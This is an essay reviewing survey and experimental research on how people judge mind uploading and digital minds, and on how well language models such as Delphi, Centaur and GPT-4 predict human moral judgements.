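An AI that could work out people's values about uploads should at least be able to account for what people already say about them. Since 2018, researchers have asked several thousand people about uploads and other digital minds. Some asked whether it is wrong for a man to upload himself, some whether he would survive, and some how much concern a digital copy deserves. Nearly all the answers are first reactions, because participants usually had only a few minutes to think about a case they might never have considered.

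### A scientist who wakes up inside a computer

Much of the evidence comes from Michael Laakasuo, a cognitive scientist at the University of Helsinki, and his colleagues. Their participants read a story, based on an idea from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which a scientist injects himself with tiny machines that replace his neurons one by one and copy the work of each to a computer. His body then falls limp to the floor and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants rate statements such as "The scientist acted in a morally correct fashion", and the researchers average the ratings into a score from 1 to 7.

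Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018), in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology*, reported four studies with 952 participants in total.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers varied in the story | Effect on approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 268 Americans, online | Nothing | – |
| Study 1 | 160 visitors to a Finnish library | Whether the mind goes into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain | Not significant |
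| Study 2 | 221 visitors to the same library | Whether the scientist's heart also stops, and whether the story describes his feelings afterwards | Not significant |
| Study 3 | 303 people, recruited online through Finnish student associations | Nothing | – |

In all four studies, science fiction fans approved more, and people who thought purity and decency important in moral questions approved less. In the last two studies, people with high sexual disgust also approved less. The researchers measured this by asking, for example, how disgusting it would be to hear two strangers having sex.

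If Dan scores three points higher than Eve on the science fiction scale and three points lower on purity and on sexual disgust, the model from the last study predicts that his approval will be 3 × (0.21 + 0.14 + 0.17), or about 1.6 points, higher than hers. But the three scales together explained only 9 per cent of the variation in that study, and the best model in any of the four studies explained about a third.

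The visitors in Study 1 also filled in a standard questionnaire about ten basic values, such as power and hedonism. Only attachment to tradition was related to approval, and the relation disappeared once the researchers controlled for moral concerns and interest in science fiction. This is weak evidence against de Font-Reaulx's idea that we can infer a person's unknown values from her known ones. He could reply that the questionnaire is too coarse, and that purity is a value too.

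The finding on suicide is hard to interpret. Laakasuo and colleagues concluded that people who condemn suicide are more accepting of uploading, so participants probably did not see the scientist's act as suicide. But they also described higher scores on their scale as meaning greater acceptance of suicide. If that description is right, people who accept suicide tend to be more accepting of uploading. Either way, the relation disappeared once the researchers controlled for other moral concerns.

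### Disgust, calculation and the afterlife

A larger online survey of 1,007 English speakers confirmed the link with sexual disgust. Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, found a correlation of −0.32 between sexual disgust and approval, so sexual disgust accounts for about a tenth of the variation in approval. Disgust at germs and dirt hardly mattered. Laakasuo told PsyPost (2021) that his group had repeated the result "over and over again" but could not make sense of it. One guess, from the 2018 paper, is that uploading seems to treat the mind as an object, and some of the questions about sexual disgust are also about being treated as an object. Participants did not find the story itself very disgusting, with average ratings below 3 on a scale from 1 to 7.

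An AI could use this correlation to predict who will object without understanding the objection. To predict a considered judgement, it would also have to know what the person thinks of her own reaction, because people who feel the same disgust could reach different verdicts. On Wentworth and Lorell's account, she might decide that her disgust has little to do with her values, as with the ant larvae. Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, instead regarded his disgust as a form of wisdom and openly appealed to it when he condemned such technologies.

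In the 2021 survey, approval was also higher among people who were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, and among those who scored high on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends. The second finding needs more caution because the researchers had predicted a link with psychopathy before collecting the data, and tried Machiavellianism only after that link proved fragile. If both findings hold, some people may approve of uploading because it could prevent many deaths, and others because they hope it would give them power.

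Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality*, compared approval among the same 1,007 people according to their beliefs about life after death. Approval averaged 4.58 among those who believed there was no afterlife, 4.21 among those who were unsure and 3.91 among believers. This analysis was exploratory too. Laakasuo and colleagues argue that expecting an afterlife might give people less use for uploading but wouldn't explain why they disapprove of it, since most people don't need glasses and nobody condemns those who wear them. They suspect that believers also hold other moral views, for instance that only God may decide when a life ends.

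Believers' and non-believers' ratings overlap a great deal. The published margins of error imply a standard deviation of about 1.45 points within each group, more than twice the average difference between the groups. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen non-believer would approve more than a randomly chosen believer only about 63 per cent of the time. An AI could therefore infer little about a person's view of uploading from her view of the afterlife.

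The story also leaves out much of what makes the visitor's request difficult. Participants read that the scientist wakes up inside the computer, which assumes that the upload is conscious and that it is him. He volunteers, nobody makes a second copy, and nothing bad happens to him afterwards. The ratings therefore measure what people think of a man who volunteers for a successful upload, not what they think the upload is or how others may treat it.

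### How much concern a digital copy deserves

The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, has asked more directly about the treatment of digital minds. In late 2021 it surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,232 Americans in the first wave of its survey on AI, morality and sentience. About 75 per cent agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* reports that concern depended on the kind of AI. Exact digital copies of human brains got an average rating of 3.33, higher than some other kinds.

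Many people wanted both to protect such minds and to stop anyone from making them. About 58 per cent supported a ban on developing sentience in AI. Yet 68 per cent wanted to protect sentient AIs from physical damage without their consent, 76 per cent from retaliatory punishment and 82 per cent from people who would deliberately hurt them. These views are consistent, since someone may oppose creating uploads because she thinks they would matter and expects their owners to mistreat them. An AI that saw her turn the visitor away could easily conclude that she did not care about uploads.

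The questions describe the AIs as sentient, so the answers show what people think they would owe to a digital mind that could feel. People who agree on this may still disagree about whether an upload of their neighbour could feel.

Opinions about AI have also shifted. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) analysed answers from 3,500 people in one survey wave from 2021 and two from 2023. In 2021, Americans already attributed a good deal of mind to AI and showed considerable concern for its welfare. Both had risen significantly by 2023, according to a later review by the Sentience Institute. ChatGPT was released between those dates, though the surveys cannot show that it caused the change. One danger of freezing a value component is that it may go out of date, as one copied from someone in 2021 might have done by 2023.

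The Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024* compared a nationally representative sample with one from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. The Prolific users showed less moral concern for AI, even after the researchers allowed for demographic differences. Laakasuo's 1,007 participants also came from Prolific, so their ratings may not represent the wider public, although approving of a man who uploads himself is not the same as being concerned for AI.

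### Whether the person survives

Philosophers have had much longer to think about such cases. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a survey from late 2020, which 1,785 philosophers completed out of 7,685 invited from around the world who publish in English. One question asked whether mind uploading, described as "brain replaced by digital emulation", was survival or death (PhilPeople, *Survey questions*). More than half of those who answered accepted or leaned towards death, about twice as many as chose survival. The survey assigned this question to a random sixth of participants. The others who answered it had volunteered for extra questions, so philosophers interested in such puzzles may be overrepresented.

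All participants got a question about a teletransporter, a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere from new matter. The philosophers split more evenly on this question, with 35.2 per cent answering survival, 40.1 per cent answering death and 24.8 per cent giving some other answer. The copy is a living human being, so a philosopher who doubts that computers can be conscious has one less reason to call the process death.

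Philosophers' general theories don't determine their answers either. On the psychological view of personal identity, a person survives as long as her memories, character and other mental features continue in the right way, which seems to imply that the traveller survives. But 705 philosophers accepted or leaned towards the psychological view and only 555 said that the traveller survives, so at least 150 of the 705 did not give that answer. Some of them may have skipped the question, and others may think that a copy made from new matter does not continue a mind in the right way. An AI that predicted these answers only from the theory each philosopher held would get many of them wrong.

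The survey shows that people can think about personal identity for years and still disagree. It doesn't show that they would disagree forever, or that more thought changed any of their minds. It also doesn't show what they value, because a philosopher who calls uploading death might be content to leave a digital successor behind.

*The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2* asked people how much they cared about a future upload of themselves, rather than whether they would survive uploading. The respondents were interested in cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, so the results can't be generalised to the public. Even in this group, most people said they cared less about the upload, but 43 per cent said they cared as much about the person they would be 200 years after a destructive upload as about themselves today. The survey's author was baffled by the 43 per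 cent, and wondered whether they would really be as willing to take a 1 per cent risk of dying today as to impose the same risk on the simulated person in 200 years. Some of them might hesitate, which would suggest that their answers depended on how he had put the question.

### Whether the route changes the answer

There is little evidence on uploads themselves, but some evidence from other areas suggests that how people reach a judgment can change what they conclude. People give different answers to moral dilemmas when they are in a good mood, and some of Slovic and Tversky's participants changed their minds about a puzzle after hearing an argument.

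The Finnish library experiments come closest to showing how people decide, because they varied the story. Laakasuo and colleagues concluded that people object to transferring a mind, wherever it goes. That conclusion is too strong, because only about 40 people judged each destination. If ratings varied as much as they did in the later survey, the experiment would more often than not have missed a real half-point difference between two destinations. In a larger comparison, describing the scientist's feelings also had no significant effect. Byrnes's account of sympathy might lead you to expect one, but participants were judging whether the scientist had acted rightly, and he was not in pain.

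None of these changes altered the assumption that the scientist survives. The story could instead have said that he dies and a program that remembers his childhood starts up. Both endings fit the same physical events, so comparing them would test whether the wording determines people's judgments.

The order of the questions might matter too. The visitors in Study 2 answered questions about death and suicide before they read the story. Laakasuo and colleagues had removed 8 of the 15 death questions in the original scale to avoid making people think about death, so they evidently thought that earlier questions could influence later answers, but they did not test this by varying the order. They also asked each person only once, so the studies don't show whether answers would change after a week of reading and discussion. In the 2021 survey, half the participants finished within 34 minutes, and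 in that time they also answered personality questions and judged 12 moral dilemmas.

The link between science fiction and approval of uploading may exist because fans have thought about uploads for longer. A fan may have encountered dozens of fictional uploads, including some who suffer, which gives her more comparisons to draw on. But people who already like the idea of uploading may also choose to read about it. Or open-minded people may like both, although openness to experience did not predict approval in Study 1. An experiment that gave people different stories about uploads to read could help separate these explanations.

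Some of these patterns don't seem to carry over to other technologies. In *The shallow of your smile*, researchers asked 303 people about devices that alter how someone's voice sounds. Those familiar with science fiction were again more accepting. But people who cared about purity were no more likely to object, and if anything were slightly more accepting. An AI that had learned from Laakasuo's studies that such people disapprove of technologies that alter the self would have wrongly predicted that they would object to these devices.

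### When there is no single answer to return

Suppose a woman rates uploading at 5 if she first thinks of it as a way to live longer, and at 3 if she first thinks of it as a kind of suicide. Laakasuo and colleagues have suggested both readings of their story. Once she has considered both, she may settle on the same rating whichever came first. If she does, that rating is a reasonable candidate for her considered judgement, and the AI has something definite to predict.

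But the first comparison might keep its influence even after she has heard the second. She could then sincerely reach either of two ratings, and nothing in her mind would determine which one is hers. Even a perfect copy of her value component would return 5 or 3, depending on how the AI described the case. An average of 4 would be a rating she didn't reach under either description. The AI could report both ratings and explain why they differ, or it could fix a procedure in advance, such as which facts she hears and in what order. The choice of procedure would then partly determine the answer, and someone would have to defend that choice.

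Researchers could test how common this is by giving each half of a group a different comparison first, then showing everyone both and asking again a week later. If the two halves still gave different average ratings, the order of the comparisons would have had a lasting effect. The participants would have to be people, since rewording a question may change a language model's answers for reasons that don't apply to people.

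Disagreement between people is a separate problem, with much stronger evidence. Laakasuo's participants gave uploading an average rating of about 4.2, close to the middle of the scale. An AI that reported only this average would suggest that people are lukewarm, when many approve and many disapprove. It would do better to report the whole distribution, including people who reject the question. Many of the philosophers may have rejected it.

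If the AI acts for one person, it can use the share of people who hold each view as its initial probabilities and adjust them as it learns about her, as in de Font-Reaulx's method. If it acts for a whole society, it also needs a rule for combining people's views. Suppose 100 people split over uploading as the philosophers did over the teletransporter, so that about 40 call it death, 35 call it survival and 25 say something else. Following the most common answer would mean treating uploading as death for everyone, while letting each person decide for herself would allow at least the 35 who call it survival to go ahead. The AI can't work out which rule to use from surveys of what people think about uploads.

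Letting each person decide is also less attractive when the question is how to treat uploads that already exist. If an owner wrongly thinks that pausing his upload is harmless, the upload is harmed. The upload might also have its own views on being paused, and an AI that reported "what people think" would have to say whether it had counted them.

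## Tests of language models as predictors of human judgement

An AI that serves a whole society can't run a survey for every new case, so it needs to predict what people would say. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are obvious candidates. They learn to predict the next word by training on enormous amounts of text, and companies then train them further to give answers that people like. They have no built-in theory of human thinking, and they don't have to reach an answer the way a person would.

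If a language model could predict people's verdicts even on unfamiliar cases, an AI might not need an explicit model of human reasoning, although the language model might have learned an implicit one from text. Language models also let researchers test separation by having one program describe a case and another judge it, then seeing whether the pair predicts people's verdicts as well as a single model does. Researchers can check both kinds of prediction against real people, whereas the walkers in Shah and colleagues' mazes had only the values they were given.

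### Delphi and everyday verdicts

In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Delphi on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, mostly from educated white Americans doing paid tasks online. Delphi takes a description and returns a verdict without using a list of principles or intermediate steps. Its verdicts matched people's on 92.8 per cent of unseen situations from the same collection. GPT-4 scored 79.5 per cent without examples, and the older GPT-3 improved from 60.2 to 82.8 per cent when examples were added to its instructions.

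Those test situations resembled the ones in the training data. As a harder test, Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 new situations with varying amounts of context. Delphi's answers depend heavily on context. It labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. When added context changed people's verdict, Delphi's always moved in the same direction. The changes matched in both direction and size 74.5 per cent of the time.

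So a program can predict how people will judge many new combinations without an explicit model of how they reason. But Delphi was more accurate when its training included combinations. It reached 89.7 per cent accuracy with a training set that mixed simple situations, such as "speaking", with complicated ones, such as "speaking loudly in a library", and 87.1 per cent with a set seven times as large that had only simple situations. Delphi could also draw on familiar judgements about bears, children and rescues. An upload isn't a new combination in this sense, because people disagree about which familiar thing it resembles.

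Delphi sometimes makes mistakes that people rarely make, for instance about "performing genocide if it creates jobs". Jiang and colleagues therefore built a version that breaks a situation into parts and collects verdicts on them, both from Delphi and from hand-written rules such as "do not kill". It then chooses the overall verdict that conflicts with the fewest of these. This raised accuracy by 3.7 per cent on morally charged trick questions and lowered it by 2.0 per cent on ordinary situations, so explicit reasoning helped somewhat on unusual questions. But to apply "do not kill" to the deletion of an upload, the program would first have to determine whether deleting one is killing.

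Small changes in wording can also change a question's meaning. Delphi failed to affirm 1.3 per cent of about 8,000 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", but only 0.2 per cent when the statements were that people *should* have the right. People might likewise say that uploads have no rights today but ought to have some. An AI would have to identify which of these two judgements it was predicting.

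### Centaur and the experiments of psychology

Binz and colleagues tried to predict human behaviour much more broadly. They introduced their model in *Centaur* (2024) and published a revised paper in 2025. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that anyone can download, on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), though a critical comment, reports that Centaur outperformed the best specialised model for every task.

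The comment objects that Centaur is a step towards a model of "behavior sans cognition", which predicts what people do without explaining how they think. An AI that has to answer the visitor needs only the right answer, so it could do without the explanation. The objection matters more for cases outside the training data, because without knowing why Centaur's predictions are right, nobody can tell where they will stop being right. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises the related worry that Centaur's success may reflect peculiarities of its training data.

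Centaur also has the help of a participant's earlier choices when it predicts her next one, because each prompt (the text given to a language model) includes her whole session. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues compared Centaur with Llama and with specialised models on both prediction and generated behaviour. A model might be good at continuing a real person's choices but poor at producing realistic ones from scratch. With uploads, the AI would have no earlier choices to continue.

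### When one word changes the meaning

Bowers and colleagues complained that Centaur had not faced difficult tests. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) set out to provide one in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. An earlier study had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's. Schröder and colleagues took 30 of these scenarios and changed their meaning by altering a few words, sometimes a single letter. Each of 374 Americans rated either the original or the changed versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The researchers gave the same task to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, along with some example ratings.

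| Original | Changed version | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the beard off a local elder to shame him | … to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Worked to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | … rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats | … to kill rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
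| Found an expensive briefcase and tried to locate its owner | … to locate its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |

The correlation between people's ratings and each model's was at least 0.97 on the original scenarios, but between 0.46 and 0.64 on the changed ones. People's ratings moved by 2.20 points on average, Centaur's by 1.25, Llama's by 1.18, GPT-3.5's by 0.75 and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. Training on 10 million human choices therefore made Centaur hardly more responsive to the changes than the Llama model it came from.

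Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise by similarity of text rather than meaning, and should not replace people in psychological studies. The first conclusion is too general to rest on four models. Delphi, which had been trained on many situations that differ by a few words, adjusted well to added context, so the weakness may depend on training. Some of the changed scenarios are also bizarre, such as closing a lift door on "an elderly mosquito", although the instructions warned that strange wording was not a mistake. But the experiment shows that near-perfect agreement on familiar scenarios is weak evidence of agreement on slightly different ones. An AI would make the same sort of error if it treated switching off a computer that runs someone's upload like switching off any other computer.

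People also disagreed with one another more about the changed scenarios, with a wider spread of ratings for 28 of the 30. An average is therefore a poorer summary of what people think in the cases where an AI would most need a summary.

### What newer models change

A good predictor should change its answer when, and only when, the meaning of a case changes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models keep their answers when only the wording changes. It alters personal disputes from an internet forum by changing trivial details, switching the narrator from first to third person, or adding a sentence meant to shift the blame. Two reviewers checked 100 altered disputes and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict.

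*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports that such irrelevant changes severely affected four language models on a published scenario about insider trading. Three others, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B, never broke the rule in 27,000 trials, whatever the wording. On this scenario, the finding that verdicts depend on surface details does not hold for these newer models. But they may have done well because they learned in training to recognise this particular story and refuse. The paper's main tests therefore use new scenarios with no published answer.

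Some criticism of language models' moral reasoning partly reflects flaws in the tests. Many benchmarks score a model's moral reasoning against a rubric of criteria that a good answer should meet. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) rewrote 5,043 such criteria and left another 6,407 unchanged. The average score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 58.5 to 96.3 on the rewritten criteria and stayed at about 87 on the others. Low scores on the original benchmark are therefore weak evidence that models reason badly. The new scores are not strong evidence that they reason well, either, since two much smaller models averaged 94.4 on the rewritten criteria.

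A language model can also agree with people about a verdict but disagree about the reasons for it. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), people and five language models read about someone who either disclosed something or kept silent, and rated that person's character and motives from 1 to 6. Most of the models, like people, judged disclosure more favourably than silence. But on average they rated prosocial motives (a wish to help others) 1.13 points higher than people did, and competitive motives 1.07 points lower. People were more inclined to suspect a competitive motive when the person disclosed something, while the models' ratings of that motive either hardly rose or changed inconsistently.

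A high correlation would not reveal an error like this. If people rate three motives 2, 3 and 4 and a model rates them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is perfect even though each of the model's ratings is one point too high. The error matters for the same reason as the difference between Ann and Ben. Suppose a model correctly predicts that people would approve of a company that makes uploads, but rates the company's motives as kinder than people do. It could then fail to predict how people would react to news that the company was selling copies.

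The same research group has since put questions about motives to models from the autumn of 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, sending each model 9,600 requests for each version of the survey. The title of the resulting paper, *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), suggests that the problem persists. Part of the reason may be that companies train chatbots to be pleasant, which does not necessarily make them good at predicting people who think badly of each other.

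### One program to describe, another to judge

The most direct tests of separation use a language model to describe a case and a much simpler method to reach the verdict. Kwon et al. (2023) proposed this design in *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*. Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024) developed a fuller version in a paper of the same title, using 148 scenarios about when it is acceptable to break a rule against jumping a queue, damaging someone's property, or jumping into a pool with a big splash.

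In one scenario, a stranger offers Hank $1,000 to break all the windows in his neighbour's house, and Hank does it without asking the neighbour. The system handles the case in three steps:

1. Psychologists have already chosen the features that matter, namely how much the stranger offers and how much it would cost to repair the damage.
2. GPT-4 reads the story and fills in the numbers. Suppose it finds an offer of $1,000 and estimates the repairs at $3,000.
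3. A formula turns the numbers into the probability that someone will find Hank's act acceptable:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(offer − β × cost))).

Here β is how heavily the cost counts and γ is how sharply people respond to the difference. With invented values of 1 for β and 0.001 for γ, the probability is 12 per cent. If the stranger had offered $5,000, it would be 88 per cent, roughly because the neighbour might well have agreed to an offer that let Hank pay for the windows and have money left over.

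The table compares this system with GPT-4 alone and with other versions. The error is the average gap between the predicted and actual probability that people find an act acceptable.

| Method | Accuracy | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 answers directly | 84.3% | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 writes out its reasoning first | 79.6% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4 first answers questions based on theories of moral reasoning | 72.1% | 0.37 |
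| GPT-4 chooses the features and fills them in; a fitted formula judges | 83.3% | 0.10 |
| Psychologists choose the features; GPT-4 fills them in; their model judges | 84.1% | 0.11 |
| Psychologists choose the features; people fill them in; the same model judges | 88.1% | 0.08 |

The 2023 version claimed an improvement of 18 percentage points in accuracy over an older language model. By 2024, GPT-4 did just as well on its own, so the design is no longer useful for getting more yes-or-no answers right.

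The formulas' advantage over GPT-4 in predicting how divided people are is more interesting, because language models often lean too far towards one side. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), large models' answers match people's overall preferences about whom a self-driving car should spare, but are exaggerated, almost all-or-nothing. This would be a serious fault in predicting judgements about uploads, on which people disagree so much. Part of the formulas' advantage probably arises because researchers fitted them to people's answers, whereas GPT-4 answered without seeing any.

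Kwon and colleagues also tried a case where no existing rule applies. Some people on a lake want to use a powerful new fishing hook. One person using it makes little difference, but if too many do, the fish will die out. The formula compares how well things would go if nobody used the hook with how well they would go if everyone who wanted to did. GPT-4 alone was right half the time, no better than chance. When GPT-4 supplied the numbers and the formula determined the verdicts, all of them were right.

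This is the best evidence in these tests that separation can work. The second step uses little human reasoning, and its input is a description made up of numbers that any intelligent machine could produce. But psychologists supplied the formula, after working out that people ask "what if everyone did that?" in such cases. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that most moral questions have no such formula yet, and that choosing the right one for a new case is an open problem. Nobody knows which formula, if any, describes how people judge the deletion of an upload.

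GPT-4's estimates were also more accurate than people's, which made the predictions slightly worse because the formulas describe how people judge given their own estimates. GPT-4 correctly estimated how the fishing would go, while people expected trouble before the number of users reached the danger point. People also tended to overestimate the cost of property damage. To predict someone's immediate answer, an AI therefore has to account for her mistakes as well as her values. To predict her considered judgement, the accurate estimates might be the right ones to use, which is what Wentworth had in mind. The experiment can't test this, because the participants gave only immediate answers.

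Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, used less prior theory. They asked 101 people to blame, support or stay neutral about 300 versions of six actions, such as lying for one's own benefit or killing to protect someone. Their program sorts the versions of each action into groups that people judged similarly. A language model lists descriptive features of each group, and the program learns how much weight to give each feature when placing a scenario in a group. The program predicted the majority's answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for language models asked directly. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so the direct answers are a weak baseline.

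The paper's own example shows how hard it is to describe a case neutrally. A farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night, and 59 per cent of people support him. The program places this scenario in the right group partly by using the feature "Armed attacker", although the stranger isn't described as armed. The supposedly neutral description therefore contains an interpretation that bears on the verdict, as would a description that called an upload "a person".

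### Looking for moral parts inside a language model

Instead of building a separate value component, researchers can look for one that has formed during training. They search for features, here meaning patterns of activity inside the model that become strong for a certain kind of text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that responds to graphic suffering, such as a passage about maggots eating a rabbit alive, and others for authority and sanctity. Finding such features does not show that a value component has begun to form, because a program can recognise that a text is about suffering without judging that suffering is bad.

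There is also reason to doubt that such features respond to morality at all. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examines 14 models and finds features that respond almost as strongly to an unfinished sentence saying that a rainy season's harvest "is morally" as they do to a real moral case. They hardly respond to a real case when the word "morally" is missing. The paper also locates attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. These depend less on wording, since the models need them even when the prompt uses a different word or asks no question. But only some of the models need them when choosing between two options. According to the paper, the result about features may be due to the method used to find them rather than to something the models lack.

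If a language model cleanly separated valuing from its other processing, that would show that a system trained on human text can do so, but not that people do. The finding about the system is closer to what Wentworth needs for his AI.

### Reasoning before answering

Companies already train language models using something like an artificial value component, called a reward model, which scores how good people would find an answer. Some reward models give the score immediately, while others write an analysis first. If imitating the steps of human reasoning helps with unfamiliar cases, the models that write an analysis should do better on material unlike their training data. Several studies have made a similar comparison with language models that give moral verdicts.

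Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, tested 12 open models on four collections of moral questions. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before answering raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points over asking for the answer alone. The gain was 3.7 points when the model was told to reason from a particular list of values and an ethic of care, and 7.3 points when it was told to start from first principles. The researchers had picked the last two methods after trying many on two of the models and the same four collections, so the gains might be smaller on new questions. *Pragmatic Inference for Moral Reasoning* (2025) also reports that models generalise better on three kinds of moral task when they work through what a situation implies.

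In Kwon and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 5 points when it wrote out its reasoning and by 12 when it worked through questions from moral theory. The same questions had slightly improved an older model's accuracy. So more reasoning steps do not always bring a model closer to people's verdicts. A plausible explanation is that people often judge these cases quickly, so a model that reasons its way to a careful position moves away from their verdicts. If so, the less accurate answers might be closer to considered judgement, but an experiment that records only quick answers could not test this.

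*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) tests the effects of training a small language model on its own assessments of moral arguments. The training dilemmas came from literature, while the tests used quite different material, including 1,391 everyday requests for advice and 709 fables. The paper distinguishes consistency, such as giving the same verdict when the options appear in reverse order, from validity, which includes keeping to a judgement when the person asking has built a doubtful assumption into the question. It concludes that the training made models "decisive but pliable". An AI like that might answer the visitor firmly and still accept her description of uploads without question.

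A model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. The model could settle on a verdict first and then write a justification, as people sometimes do. To test this, researchers could remove a sentence from the reasoning, such as a claim that an uploaded mind doesn't matter because it has no body, and see whether the verdict changes. But they don't always have the full text. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five leading models' quick answers with their answers after reasoning, and had the full reasoning from DeepSeek and Qwen but only summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic.

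### Answers a model may have read

A language model that correctly predicted what people think of uploads might only be repeating views from its training text. People have argued about uploads online for decades, and the training text almost certainly includes novels and philosophy papers about them, and perhaps the results of the Finnish studies. The same doubt applies to GPT-5 in the insider trading scenario. To rule this out, researchers could write new upload cases, survey people about them, and test only models whose training ended before the survey. Even then, the models could draw on existing writing about uploads, an advantage an AI would lack when facing a truly new technology that nobody had written about.

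A model's predictions also depend on the kind of judgements researchers collected. Delphi learned from workers' judgements of one-line situations, and Schröder and colleagues' participants rated 30 scenarios in a row. A model that matched such answers perfectly would predict people's first reactions, but it might not predict who would change their mind after thinking it over.

Most tests also reward a model for always giving a verdict, even when the description of a case leaves out something important. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), models have to find the morally relevant features of a case, say how much each one matters and why, and notice when they need more information. Given the visitor's request, a model that did this well would ask what she plans to do with the uploads before predicting whether you would let her make them.
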